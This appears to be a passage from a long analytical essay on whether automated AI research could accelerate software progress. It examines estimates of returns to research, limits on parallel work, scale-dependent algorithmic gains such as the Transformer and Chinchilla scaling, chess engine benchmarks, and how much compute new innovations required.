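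Bloom and his co-authors put r at about 0.32 for the US economy as a whole, which means research effort has to rise almost ninefold for technology to double. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* repeated the analysis and got 0.25. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses similar figures, with λ at 0.75 and β at 2.4. These imply a φ of −1.4, so past progress would make new progress much harder.

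But ideas can get harder to find while r stays well above 1. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) notes that sustaining Moore's law, the exponential improvement of computer chips, took many more researchers over time. Yet Eth and Davidson cite an earlier estimate by Davidson that r has been about 7 for computer hardware, and about 5 for graphics chips from 2006 to 2022, meaning that the cost of computing halved five to seven times each time cumulative research spending doubled. They caution that these figures may be somewhat too high.

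The decline in progress per researcher is evidence against a strong recombination loop. If φ were 1 or more, a fixed number of researchers could sustain exponential growth or better by building on past ideas. Unless duplicated work explains the whole decline, φ must be below 1 in these fields. Progress could still accelerate if the technology itself supplied the extra researchers.

### Estimates for software

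The most detailed software data come from Stockfish, an open-source chess engine whose developers estimate how many Elo points each change adds. Epoch AI converted these points into the extra computing time that would have given the same improvement, and measured research effort by the number of tests that developers ran on proposed changes. It estimated an r of 0.83 with a standard error of 0.15, which means that each doubling of effort made the engine about 1.8 times as efficient.

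The estimate of 0.83 is slightly below the threshold of 1, but the data don't rule out a value above 1. The estimate also uses tests to measure effort, so if testing grew faster than the amount of work developers did, the return to their work would be higher than 0.83.

For each of four other fields, Epoch AI had only one data point, the average rate of progress. It started with a wide range of plausible values for r and used the data point to narrow that range. It measured research effort by the number of people who published relevant papers. Ho and Whitfill later made a similar estimate for language models in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), but measured effort by the number of papers.

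| Field | Central estimate of r | 90 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Stockfish | 0.83 | About 0.6 to 1.1 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 | Includes 1 |
| Computer vision | 1.4 | 0.8 to 2.4 |
| Reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) | 1.6 | Includes 1 |
| SAT solvers | 3.5 | Includes 1 |
| Language models | 1.9 | 1.1 to 3.2 |

Epoch AI gives the Stockfish estimate more weight than its other four because the data are better. But chess engines resemble AI research less than computer vision does, so it isn't obvious which estimate is the better guide.

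The figure for language models is the only one whose whole interval lies above 1, but Ho and Whitfill doubt the data behind it, because papers on language processing leave out research in other fields that language models use. For example, the Transformer relies on residual connections, which let signals skip layers, a technique that drew heavily on work in computer vision.

Ho and Whitfill therefore tried a second measure, based on OpenAI's staff and compute from 2022 to 2025. They estimate that staff grew about 2.3-fold a year and compute about 3.7-fold. If compute gets two thirds of the weight, about its share of research spending, total effort grew about 3.2-fold a year. Training efficiency grew about threefold. The ratio of efficiency growth to effort growth on a logarithmic scale, r, is then about 0.96, half the estimate based on papers. This measure also counts compute as part of research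 effort, so r would be lower still if compute stopped growing.

### How the assumed rate of progress changes r

This second estimate depends heavily on the threefold figure for software progress. With the same inputs, Epoch AI's more recent best guess of tenfold a year would give an r of 2, and its range of twofold to fiftyfold would give an r from 0.6 to 3.4.

Eth and Davidson had already argued in 2025 that threefold a year, or a doubling every eight months, was "likely conservative" because it leaves out improvements made after pre-training, such as fine-tuning, better prompts and software that lets a model use tools. A single improvement of this kind often raises performance as much as a fivefold increase in training compute would, at least in particular domains. The cost of running a model of a given ability has also halved about every 3.6 months, though part of that comes from cheaper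 hardware and lower profit margins. Eth and Davidson settled on a doubling time of about six months, or fourfold a year.

A later paper, Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), uses a doubling time of three months, which is 16-fold growth a year. It measures software by how many extra AI researchers would be equally useful. It argues that doubling training efficiency is more useful than doubling the number of AI researchers, because developers can use the saved compute to train more capable ones.

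The argument that threefold is too low is convincing for software progress as a whole, but a higher rate raises r only if the measure of effort covers the same activities as the measure of progress. For instance, an estimate that counts the gains from better data but leaves out the people who produce it would make research look more productive than it is.

Eth and Davidson's own estimate starts from the 1.4 for computer vision. They allow up to a doubling for improvements that multiply with better training methods, and another for new capabilities, which gives a range of roughly 1 to 4. They then reduce it to between 0.5 and 2 for a world in which the stock of hardware stays fixed. Forethought's later paper sets out its adjustments one at a time:

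| Adjustment | r afterwards |
|---|---|
| Starting point, from computer vision | 1.4 |
| Better training also produces more capable models | 2.8 |
| Developers improve models after pre-training | 4 |
| Compute for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers can no longer find methods suited to ever larger machines | 1.7 |
| Returns worsen as software approaches its limits | 1.2 |

Most of these steps are judgements, and leaving out either of the upward adjustments would bring the final figure below 1. Forethought allows for this with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. Its 60 percent probability that progress would accelerate follows directly from the width of that range, so it is no more reliable than the adjustments.

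### Why r can't isolate recombination

Even an exact value of r would not determine how much past ideas help. If software grows by 20 percent a year and research effort by 10 percent, r is about 2. In that case, λ could be 1 and φ 0.5, λ could be 0.5 and φ 0.75, or λ could be 2 and φ 0. The last combination would mean that past progress neither helps nor hinders.

Published figures differ in this way. Chan and colleagues averaged Ho and Whitfill's estimates for three fields and got a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01. That puts φ at −0.01, so past progress would help and hinder further progress almost equally. The acceleration in their calculation comes entirely from λ, which implies that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast. Ho and Whitfill call values of λ above 1 unrealistic and say that their data can't determine the exponents separately. Forethought's median assumptions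 include a β of 0.25, which puts φ at 0.75 and would mean that past progress helps a great deal.

The difference also affects how quickly progress would accelerate. With Chan and colleagues' figures, each doubling of efficiency takes 76 percent as long as the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, progress becomes more than ten times as fast within about a year and a half. With Forethought's median figures, each doubling takes about 97 percent as long as the one before, and a tenfold speed-up would take about 66 doublings even if r never fell. Forethought still expects rapid progress, mainly because of a one-time jump when AI takes over the research, which is about eightfold in its median case.

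Knowing φ would also not show how much recombination contributes, because φ combines several effects. Suppose that each time software efficiency doubles, new combinations raise the pace of progress by 74 percent, while the loss of easy ideas lowers it by 34 percent. Multiplied together, these effects raise the pace by about 15 percent, which corresponds to a φ of 0.2. A field with little recombination and few exhausted ideas could have the same φ.

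φ can be positive without recombination. If gains multiply, as in the toy example of a program that improves by 10 percent a month, φ is 1. Recombination or better tools would raise φ from there, and the loss of easy ideas would lower it. By this reasoning, a φ of 0.75 means that the loss of easy ideas slightly outweighs recombination and better tools.

Ideas that cross between fields make the estimate harder to interpret. When language researchers adopt a technique from computer vision, they are recombining ideas, but the estimate counts the gain as a result of their own effort. The NanoGPT speedrun has the same problem. After record 19, each 1 percent improvement took a roughly constant amount of labour. Taken literally, that implies a φ near 1, but METR's count of hours excludes the research behind the ideas that contributors imported.

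Exchange between fields could also make growth accelerate even when no single field would do so alone. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models an economy in which research in one sector makes research in others more productive. This feedback can offset diminishing returns within each sector, and so can higher output, which pays for more research. In one simulation, full automation of software research and 5 percent automation elsewhere lead to infinite growth within six years. This result is a reason not to treat one field's r as decisive, but the model is simple and its links between sectors are hard to measure.

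### Whether more researchers can work at once

The production function has another weakness, which matters most when the number of researchers rises very quickly. With a fixed λ, enough researchers could make progress arbitrarily fast. If λ is 0.75, going from 1,000 researchers to 1 million makes progress about 180 times as fast. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* mentions an alternative in which the growth rate depends on the logarithm of the number of researchers, so the same increase would only double the growth rate. It is hard to tell from past data which is right, because research effort in the US economy grew by only about 4.3 percent a year between 1930 and 2015.

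*From AGI to ASI* argues that it would be a strong assumption that hundreds of thousands or millions of artificial researchers would have a negligible effect, and therefore suggests that diminishing returns may be only a minor friction. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, agrees that automation would greatly speed up research but questions how many researchers could work usefully at the same time.

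Trammell, head of economics at Epoch AI, starts with a difference between research and ordinary production. Two identical factories make twice as many goods as one, but two teams that discover the same algorithm have produced only one algorithm. Extra researchers speed up progress only if they can divide the work into different useful tasks, do them at the same time, and recombine the results.

Trammell gives the example of a factory that makes robots. Adding any number of today's engineers to the team would not double the factory's productivity in ten minutes, because people have to identify, build and test improvements, probably over several rounds. A good enough simulator of the production line would let them test many changes at once. Trammell calls such tools "parallelization technology", and includes software that coordinates teams of AI agents. In his model, effective research effort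 depends on whichever is scarcer, researchers or the capacity to use them in parallel.

In Trammell's first case, this capacity grows at least as fast as the number of researchers, so the standard result still holds. In the second, it grows more slowly than the number of researchers but faster than the technological frontier. Growth still explodes, but later. In the third, it grows only fast enough to sustain exponential growth. Automation may then raise the growth rate without making it accelerate indefinitely.

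Eth and Davidson's second example can illustrate the three cases. In it, each doubling of efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers, and the next doubling takes 1.5 times as many papers.

| Growth in usable researchers per doubling | Time for the next doubling, compared with the last | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 75 percent | Explosion at the usual speed |
| 1.75 times | 86 percent | Slower explosion |
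| 1.5 times | 100 percent | Steady exponential growth |

So an r above 1 is necessary for acceleration in Trammell's model but no longer sufficient. He thinks a shortage of researchers has usually held back progress more than a shortage of parallelization technology. If so, we can learn little from historical estimates of r about a limit that would start to matter only after automation.

AI research has at least two such limits. One is that experiments are partly serial, because many calculations in a training run have to wait for the results of earlier ones. Extra computers can run more experiments at once but can't shorten each one, though faster chips or other technical advances could. The other limit is coordination, since a million AI researchers are useful only if they avoid duplicating each other's plans, learn from each other's results and combine their work.

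Recombination makes the first limit more important. Ten teams could finish ten independent improvements in one week if each took a week to develop. If each improvement builds on the one before, the work takes ten weeks however many teams there are. In the speedrun, contributors could not have tuned NorMuon before someone had invented Muon. A long chain of recombination may therefore produce better software while leaving less work for extra researchers to do in parallel.

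Coordination may be easier for AI researchers than for people. New copies of a model can start with the same knowledge and context, without years of training, and can share code, experiment logs and other machine-readable results. Trammell expects this could bring a large one-time rise in the limit on how many researchers can work together, though a growing population of AI researchers could eventually reach the new limit too.

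Identical copies also tend to have the same blind spots. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. Today's AI systems are less varied than a human team of the same size, but he expects developers could eventually make them more varied, because artificial networks are much easier to modify than brains.

Researchers have barely begun to measure these limits. Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem, such as making NanoGPT training more efficient, and recording how much progress each group makes in a fixed time. At some group size, extra agents would mostly duplicate work or add coordination overhead. His three cases differ in how far investment can raise that size. Repeating the experiment with better coordination tools would help measure this.

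The experiment would have to separate the inefficiency of working in parallel from the growing difficulty of the problem, since a larger group also uses up the easy improvements sooner. It could compare 100 agents working for one week with 10 agents working for ten weeks, so that both groups start from the same record and do the same total work. If the larger group made less progress, the growing difficulty of the problem could not explain the gap.

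## Algorithms whose gains grow with computing power

Estimates of the returns to research usually credit researchers with all measured growth in training efficiency. Some of that growth may come from bigger computers instead, because certain methods save a larger share of compute in larger training runs. These methods are called scale-dependent improvements because their compute-equivalent gain varies with the amount of compute, usually growing with it.

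### Parallel and diverging loss curves

Suppose an old method halves a model's loss with every 1,000-fold increase in compute. One new method needs a tenth as much compute as the old one to reach any given loss. Another new method halves the loss with every 100-fold increase in compute. The table shows how many units of compute each method needs to reach a given loss, with the gain over the old method in brackets.

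| Loss | Old method | Parallel method | Steeper method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1,000 | 100 (10 times) | 100 (10 times) |
| 2 | 1 million | 100,000 (10 times) | 10,000 (100 times) |
| 1 | 1 billion | 100 million (10 times) | 1 million (1,000 times) |

Each method gives a straight line on a chart with logarithmic axes. The parallel method's line has the same slope as the old method's, so the gap between them stays constant, while the steeper method's line keeps moving further away. A researcher who tested both new methods only at a loss of 4 would think they were equally good.

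For language models, researchers usually write the curve as

loss = E + k × C^(−α).

C is the compute, k is a constant, and E is the irreducible loss, which remains because no model can predict text perfectly. The exponent α sets how quickly the loss falls toward E as compute grows. If two methods have the same α, the gain from using the better one is constant across levels of compute, but if the better one has a higher α, the gain grows with compute.

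### The Transformer and the LSTM

An LSTM reads text one token at a time and carries forward a summary of what it has read, while a Transformer compares each token directly with the earlier ones. Gundlach and colleagues trained both designs at many sizes, from about 1.6 million to 29 million parameters for the Transformers and about 1.6 million to 20.5 million for the LSTMs. They set the irreducible loss at 1.9 and fitted curves to the best results from 10^16 FLOP upwards.

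The fitted exponent was 0.093 for the modern Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. Ten times as much compute therefore cuts the Transformer's reducible loss by about 19 percent and the LSTM's by about 14 percent. The Transformer's advantage grows from 7.9 times at a loss of 5.3 to 29 times at a loss of 4.4. Extending the curves to the compute developers typically used in 2017 gives an advantage of about 77 times.

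Most later changes did not affect the slope. The "Retro" Transformer, with four older components, had an exponent of 0.089, almost the same as the modern version. Replacing the Adam optimizer with a simpler one also barely changed the slope.

### Dividing compute between model and data

A developer with more compute can train a larger model, train on more text, or do both. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI recommended spending most of the extra compute on a larger model. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that the model and the data should grow by the same factor, and demonstrated this with a model called Chinchilla. Given 100 times as much compute, a developer following the 2020 advice would use a model about 29 times as large and 3.5 times as much text. Under the Chinchilla rule, both would be 10 times as large.

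Later researchers attributed the earlier mistake partly to experimenting on models that were too small and leaving some parameters out of the count. According to Gundlach and colleagues' formula, correcting the mistake saves almost no compute at 10^19 FLOP. The gain is about 1.2 times at 10^20 FLOP, 3.7 times at 1.3 × 10^22 and 18 times at 10^24.

These savings are calculated from a published loss formula, not measured in new training runs. Gundlach and colleagues also assume that developers followed the 2020 advice until they switched to the Chinchilla rule. They acknowledge that, for many models, outsiders don't know which rule the developer used.

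### Where the total gain came from

Gundlach and colleagues take 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP as a typical training run for 2023. Their curves, extrapolated to that scale, give a 352-fold gain from replacing the LSTM with a Transformer trained under the 2020 advice. Multiplying this by 3.7 for the Chinchilla correction and by about 2.6 for everything else gives a total gain of about 3,360-fold. The 2.6 already accounts for the fact that the smaller improvements combine to less than the product of their separate gains.

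The Transformer and the Chinchilla correction together provide a gain of about 1,309 times, compared with a total of 3,360 times. Because gains multiply, it is natural to measure shares of the total by logarithms. On that measure, the two together account for 88 percent of the total, and the Transformer alone accounts for 72 percent.

At 10^16 FLOP, the same method gives a total gain of about 20-fold, less than the 32-fold gain that ten years of Moore's law would bring. Developers of small models may therefore have benefited more from better chips than from better algorithms.

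*Algorithmic progress in language models* estimates a 22,000-fold gain, still 6.5 times the total of 3,360. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that the gap could come from better data, better ways of splitting text into tokens, many small unmeasured improvements, or errors in their own exponents.

### How reliable the extrapolation is

The largest models in these experiments used roughly 10^17 FLOP, so the estimate for 2023 extends the curves to about 100,000 times as much compute, and a small error in the slope has a very large effect. Gundlach and colleagues tested this by shrinking and then widening the gap between the two exponents by 25 percent. When they pivoted the curve at 10^16 FLOP, so that it still matched the measured loss there, the total gain ranged from 485 to 35,860 times.

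When they changed the slope without pivoting the curve inside the measured range, the total gain ranged from 17 times to 2.16 million times. This second test is too harsh, because the altered curves no longer fit the experiments. In both tests, the two scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of the gain.

The curves fit the measured points closely, but that doesn't rule out bad tuning. Researchers spent years learning how to scale Transformers, but Gundlach and colleagues found very little published work on scaling LSTMs. A better-tuned LSTM might have a steeper curve, which would shrink the largest item in their total. Earlier studies disagree on whether a network's design affects the slope. Several found little difference between designs, while one on speech found a steeper slope for Transformers than for LSTMs, as Gundlach and colleagues did.

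The experiments are therefore much better evidence that the Transformer's advantage grows with compute than evidence for any particular total. Some commentators quote larger totals from an earlier version of the paper.

### One design, two growth rates

In Gundlach and colleagues' series of ever larger models, the developer uses the same design every year, including a feature called mixture of experts, but 4.1 times as much compute. The models improve by 63 percent a year when compared with an LSTM, but not at all when compared with a plainer Transformer, because only the advantage over the LSTM grows with scale. Each tenfold increase in compute roughly doubles that advantage, so it grows more than 130-fold in a decade.

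The plainer version, a dense Transformer, lacks only the mixture of experts. Gundlach and colleagues assume that a mixture of experts doubles efficiency at every scale, so growth measured against the dense Transformer is zero. Both measurements are correct, but the developer had no new ideas during the decade.

*Algorithmic progress in language models* covers a period that includes the move from LSTMs to Transformers, so its estimate may include a good deal of growth that depends on rising compute. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) notes that a steeper loss curve has the same effect as multiplying the growth rate of investment in compute. By Gundlach and colleagues' figures, moving from the LSTM to the Transformer raises the growth rate of effective compute by somewhat more than a third. This contribution to growth would fall to zero if compute stopped growing.

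A smooth exponential in training efficiency is therefore poor evidence that many ideas are compounding. One large invention and a steady rise in compute can produce the same curve. Recombination helped create the Transformer, which relies on residual connections from computer vision. But the extra efficiency gains developers got each year from running it at larger scale don't show that recombination kept producing new ideas.

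The zero in this example depends on the assumption about mixture of experts. A mixture-of-experts model has many sub-networks, called experts, but uses only a few of them for each token, so it can have far more parameters without a matching increase in computation. Krajewski, Ludziejewski and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Fine-Grained Mixture of Experts*, found that the advantage of these models over dense models widens as model size and training compute grow. If that finding is right, the same series of models would also show some growth against the dense Transformer.

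Estimates of the gain from mixture-of-experts models vary widely. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, an August 2026 essay by Tillman, takes a 20-fold gain at 10^20 FLOP from Krajewski and colleagues and a 7-fold gain at 10^22 FLOP from *Towards Greater Leverage* (2025). In an example from *Joint MoE Scaling Laws* (2025), the saving at 10^20 FLOP is 40 percent, a gain of only about 1.7 times. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) gives a theoretical reason for caution, because under some conditions extra experts mainly shift the loss curve without making it steeper.

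### Gains that shrink with scale

Some improvements lose value as models grow. Wen, Hall and Ma (2025) carefully tuned and compared ten optimizers in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*. The best group, which includes the Muon optimizer from the NanoGPT speedrun, trained models with 100 million parameters 1.4 times as fast as the standard optimizer, but models with 1.2 billion parameters only 1.1 times as fast. Tillman cites a similar claim that data filtering may help small training runs but harm very large ones.

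Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, call an improvement compute-independent if it helps about equally at every scale, and compute-dependent if it helps little or does harm at small scales but helps a lot at large ones. From published results, they estimated gains of 20 to 50 times for the Transformer and 7 to 11 times for mixture of experts, both of which they class as compute-dependent. The compute-independent improvements they reviewed brought gains of 1.7 times or less.

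They then tested several improvements on models with about 50 million and 110 million parameters. Multi-query attention and sparse attention are versions of the step in which a Transformer compares tokens that use fewer computing resources. FlashAttention does the original calculation faster without changing the result.

| Change | Class | Gain, 50 million parameters | Gain, 110 million parameters |
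|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-query attention | Dependent | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention | Dependent | 0.52 | 0.96 |
| Layer normalisation | Independent | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary position encoding | Independent | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| Layer normalisation, rotary encoding and FlashAttention together | Independent | 3.48 | 1.80 |

These results support the division into two classes less well than Sanderson and colleagues suggest. The supposedly compute-independent gains shrank when the model roughly doubled in size, and the combined gain fell by almost half. The compute-dependent changes became less harmful, but neither produced a gain above 1.

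One of those figures, the gain of 0.96 for the larger model, also looks wrong. That model reached a loss of 3.418 with sparse attention and 3.542 without it, and by the paper's own definition, a change that beats the baseline's loss within the same number of steps has a gain above 1. Even if the figure is right, two similar model sizes are too few to establish a trend. Training also stopped after 50,000 of the roughly 600,000 steps in the full process.

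Josephson, one of the paper's authors, concluded in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (2025) that the largest advances needed a lot of compute to develop and validate. The Transformer doesn't fit this conclusion well. By Sanderson and colleagues' figures, the original versions took 3.3 × 10^18 and 2.3 × 10^19 FLOP to train, and the larger figure is less than a five-hundredth of the typical run in 2023. An improvement that is worth most at large scale can still be easy to notice at small scale.

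Josephson reports Tom Davidson's objection that researchers can extrapolate from small experiments, and replies that the experiments leading companies call small have grown enormously.

### Chess engines on old and new computers

Forecasters had a similar argument about chess before anyone ran these experiments on language models. In his 2021 post *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano divided progress into better software, bigger computers, and software better adapted to bigger computers. He offered up to $10,000 for an experiment that would separate their effects.

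The experiment consists of two matches between an old engine and a new one. In one, the old engine runs on a computer of its day, and the new engine gets just enough compute to beat it. In the other, the new engine runs on a modern computer, and the old engine gets as much compute as it needs to win. In Christiano's hypothetical example, the new engine needs 1 percent of the old computer's compute, while the old engine needs 10,000 times the modern computer's. The new engine would then be 100 times as efficient as the old one at the old level of play and 10,000 times as efficient at the modern level. The difference between those two efficiency gains measures adaptation to bigger computers.

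A forum contributor called hippke had already tried something close to the first match. *Measuring hardware overhang* (2020) estimates how well the engine Stockfish 8 plays with less and less compute, and *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* (2021) refines the estimate. Stockfish 8 could have matched the world champion, Garry Kasparov, on an ordinary PC from 1997. PC programs did not reach that level until about 2006, on much faster machines. On still older computers, the advantage of modern software shrinks. Leela Chess Zero, an engine based on a neural network, depends even more on modern hardware. On a slow 1990s processor, it needed about twice as much compute as Stockfish 8 to play equally well.

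In *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (2021), hippke set Rebel 6, an engine from the 1990s, against a modern Stockfish on a modern computer. Rebel lost all 1,000 games, which shows that it was much weaker but not how much more compute it would need to match Stockfish. The difference could be measured between engines closer in strength. Stockfish 3 (2013) needed about 32 times as much compute to match Stockfish 13 (2021). Computers that an enthusiast could afford became about 8 times as fast over the same period, and this faster hardware explains 30 to 50 percent of the gain in Elo.

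A gain of 32 times in eight years is about 54 percent a year. As a rough comparison at an older level of play, hippke's graphs suggest that Stockfish 8, from 2016, could have won the 1995 computer championship with about a fiftieth of the winner's compute, a gain of about 20 percent a year over 21 years. Adaptation would produce a difference in this direction, but the two figures cover different engines and periods, so progress may instead have been faster after 2013. Nobody in this exchange ran both of Christiano's matches with the same pair of engines.

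Even if programmers never adapt their software to bigger computers, an algorithm's gain can grow with compute when measured by how much more compute the old program would need to catch up. This happens when extra compute helps less at higher levels. When hippke halved Stockfish 8's compute from about 17.5 million positions per move, it lost only 14 Elo points, but halving it from about 8,500 positions cost it 335 points. If a new engine were 70 points stronger than Stockfish 8 at every level of compute, Stockfish 8 would need at least five doublings, or 32 times as much compute, to catch up from the higher level, but only about 16 percent more from the lower one.

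Returns to compute also diminish outside chess. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (2022) examined chess, Go, weather prediction, protein folding and oil exploration, and found that steady improvement took exponential growth in computing power. Computing power explained 49 to 94 percent of the improvement, depending on the field.

### What would happen if compute stopped growing

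If AI systems took over research while the stock of computers stayed fixed, scale-dependent methods would no longer become more valuable each year. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with two formulas. In the usual one, capability equals A × T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute, so doubling A always doubles capability. In an extreme scale-dependent version, capability equals T times the smaller of A and T. With T fixed at 100, raising A from 50 to 100 doubles capability from 5,000 to 10,000, but raising A further adds nothing until the developer gets more compute.

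Tillman describes the same problem in terms of pools of ideas. If all improvements were scale-independent, researchers would draw from one pool, and extra compute would only let them run more experiments. With scale-dependent improvements, new pools open as compute grows. The ideas in these pools also become easier to spot, because a method that is 100 times better stands out even if the researcher implements it badly. By now, for example, even a very poor Transformer would easily beat an LSTM.

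This could mean we should expect less progress at fixed compute. Using the earlier version of Gundlach and colleagues' paper, Tillman compares a 21,400-fold gain between 2017 and 2025 with a 155-fold gain for someone who used 10^18 FLOP throughout. At that fixed compute, efficiency doubled about every 13 months instead of every 7. Most of the smaller gain comes from a single invention, the Transformer, so progress would have been much slower in a typical period without such an invention.

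If research effort stayed the same, halving the growth rate of efficiency would halve the estimated returns to research. Ho and Whitfill's estimate of 1.9 for language models, for example, would fall to about 0.95, just below the threshold for acceleration. Forethought's earlier calculation includes a similar adjustment, from 3 to 1.7, for methods suited to ever larger machines.

Tillman also suggests that scale dependence could raise expected progress. If each level of compute opens a different pool of methods, the size of past pools is weak evidence of the size of the next one. Suppose compute grew from today's largest training runs to 10^32 FLOP and then stopped. AI researchers might then find many unexplored methods that had been useless at smaller scales. This is mainly an argument for greater uncertainty, since there is no direct evidence about what those pools contain. It also assumes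 a large increase in compute before the pause, so it gives little reason to expect faster progress if compute stopped growing now.

Both possibilities leave out how researchers choose their problems. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that AI companies may have found methods that help more at large scales because the companies were expanding their compute. With fixed compute, they would have more reason to look for methods that work well on small training runs. Chess is consistent with this, since hippke notes that nobody tunes modern engines for very slow machines. Measurements on old hardware may therefore understate what programmers could achieve on it if they tried.

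In the NanoGPT speedrun, contestants try to train a small model as quickly as possible. Even before the two large records of October 2026, they had cut its training time 33-fold in about two years, compared with the roughly 20-fold gain that Gundlach and colleagues estimate at 10^16 FLOP over a decade. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the speedrun measures time instead of FLOP and includes better use of hardware and data. Many of its early gains also came from ideas that researchers had developed elsewhere, often with more compute. Still, the speedrun results make it hard to argue that progress at a small, fixed scale must be slow.

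## Computing power as the means of testing new ideas

More compute can raise the value of methods that researchers already have, but researchers also need it to find out which new methods work. The economist Robin Hanson saw a draft of Grace's report and noticed that algorithms seemed to have improved about as fast as hardware, with growth rates well within a factor of two of each other. In 2013, he suggested that this need for compute might explain the similarity. Computing had become about a million times cheaper in four decades, so computing power per dollar grew by about 41 percent a year.

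The similarity is odd because huge companies develop hardware through closely coordinated internal research, whereas algorithms come mostly from many small groups who watch and copy each other.

Hanson considered several causes that progress in hardware and algorithms might share. Digital technologies might simply improve faster than others, but many haven't. Better programming tools might help both fields, but such tools play only a small part in accounts of either one. New algorithms might drive progress in hardware, but that didn't match what he had heard.

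Hanson favored the explanation that hardware drives progress in algorithms. On this view, decent ideas are always plentiful, but researchers can't explore most of them until computers improve. This resembles Weitzman's limit on processing ideas. Hanson later added the possibility that programmers already know better algorithms that only help on bigger machines, as with scale-dependent improvements.

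The coincidence may come partly from the choice of examples. Several of Hanson's examples were famous speedups, but Sherry and Thompson later found that about half of all algorithm families had improved little or not at all.

### How Hanson's predictions have fared

By 2013, single processors were getting faster only slowly, but the number of processors that could work in parallel was still rising quickly. Hanson therefore predicted that serial algorithms, which do one step after another, would improve more slowly, while parallel algorithms would keep improving at the same pace.

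Parallel algorithms have improved at least that fast. Neural networks train on many processors at once, and estimates of their efficiency growth range from 2.7-fold a year for the period up to 2023 to about tenfold a year more recently.

The evidence on serial algorithms is mixed. Improvement in the solver CPLEX seems to have slowed after 2002, but the slowdown began before Hanson wrote. Chess engines are hard to spread over many processors, yet Stockfish improved by about 54 percent a year between 2013 and 2021.

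Stockfish's progress is consistent with the idea that testing matters, because developers can test a serial program in parallel by playing thousands of games on separate computers. Slow growth in serial processor speed should mainly hold back algorithms that need a faster processor to be useful.

Hanson also predicted that once parallel hardware improved more slowly, all algorithms would too. This prediction hasn't had a proper test, because the total amount of AI hardware is still growing about 3.3-fold a year, according to an estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite. Most of this growth comes from buying more chips. Computing power per dollar for AI training has grown only about 1.3-fold a year, as Barnett notes in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025).

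AI algorithms have improved much faster than computing has become cheaper, but not much faster than the total amount of computing has grown. The total is more relevant to Hanson's explanation because it determines how many ideas researchers can test. But the investment that paid for the chips also paid for more researchers and better data, so similar growth rates don't establish that hardware caused the algorithmic progress.

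### How much compute recent innovations took

Barnett estimated the compute that researchers used to develop 36 innovations in pre-training. Each was used in Llama 3 or DeepSeek-V3, two leading open models, or in the earlier models they were based on. For each innovation, Barnett added up the compute used for the training runs in the paper that introduced it and recorded the speed of the hardware. The table gives five examples. For comparison, one Nvidia H100 chip performs about 1,000 trillion operations a second.

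| Innovation | Purpose | Total FLOP | Hardware (trillion operations a second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byte-pair encoding, 2016 | Splits text into tokens | 9 × 10^18 | 23 |
| Transformer, 2017 | Network design | 4 × 10^19 | 85 |
| RMSNorm, 2019 | Rescales signals | 1.4 × 10^20 | 149 |
| ZeRO, 2020 | Divides training among many chips | Negligible | 50,000 |
| FlashAttention, 2022 | Speeds up comparisons between tokens | 6.2 × 10^20 | 2,540 |

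Nine of the 36 innovations took a negligible amount of calculation. Such innovations often produce mathematically identical results faster, so developers can check them without training a whole model. They may still need a lot of hardware for a short time, as ZeRO did.

For the other innovations, the compute used in development grew 2.5-fold a year. This outpaced the fall in computing prices, so researchers must have been spending more on experiments. But Cunningham and colleagues report that the compute used to train notable models grew four- to fivefold a year. At those rates, the ratio of a typical innovation's development compute to a model's training compute would fall in five years to between a tenth and a thirtieth of its starting value. Researchers evidently didn't need to work near the frontier to discover useful methods, though companies may have tested them at larger scale before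 adopting them.

Barnett also asked how many of the innovations researchers could have developed under a legal limit on compute. A limit equal to the compute used to train GPT-2 would have ruled out about half of them, and so would a limit of eight H100 chips. Researchers could still have developed the Transformer under the hardware limit, since its developers used only about a hundredth of that capacity. Barnett concludes that such limits alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. However, the count gives the Transformer the same weight as a minor change, so ruling out half of the innovations could prevent much more or much less than half of the progress.

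The need for compute may also increase. If the trends continue, the median innovation in 2028 will take hardware equal to about 1,000 H100 chips.

The figures leave out most failed experiments, which is a serious gap in a study of testing. If researchers try 20 ideas for each one that works, and every test uses the same amount of compute, a success takes 20 times the compute of its own test. But Barnett points out that researchers with less compute would probably run smaller tests and abandon bad ideas sooner. The compute researchers actually used is therefore not the minimum they needed.

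### Whether extra researchers can replace compute

Hanson inferred that algorithms that improve themselves were less likely to make huge gains, since they would still need better hardware. That depends on how well extra research labour can make up for a shortage of compute. Economists often describe such trade-offs with a constant-elasticity formula:

pace = [α × K^ρ + (1 − α) × L^ρ]^(1/ρ).

Here K is the compute available for experiments and L is research labour, whether human or artificial. K, L and the pace of progress all equal 1 today. The weight α measures how much compute matters at the start, and ρ (rho) measures how easily one input can replace the other.

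If ρ is above 0, the inputs are substitutes, and enough labour can produce any pace of progress without more compute. If ρ is below 0, they are complements, and fixed compute caps the pace. If ρ is 0, the formula becomes K^α × L^(1 − α), so the pace has no cap, but labour has diminishing returns.

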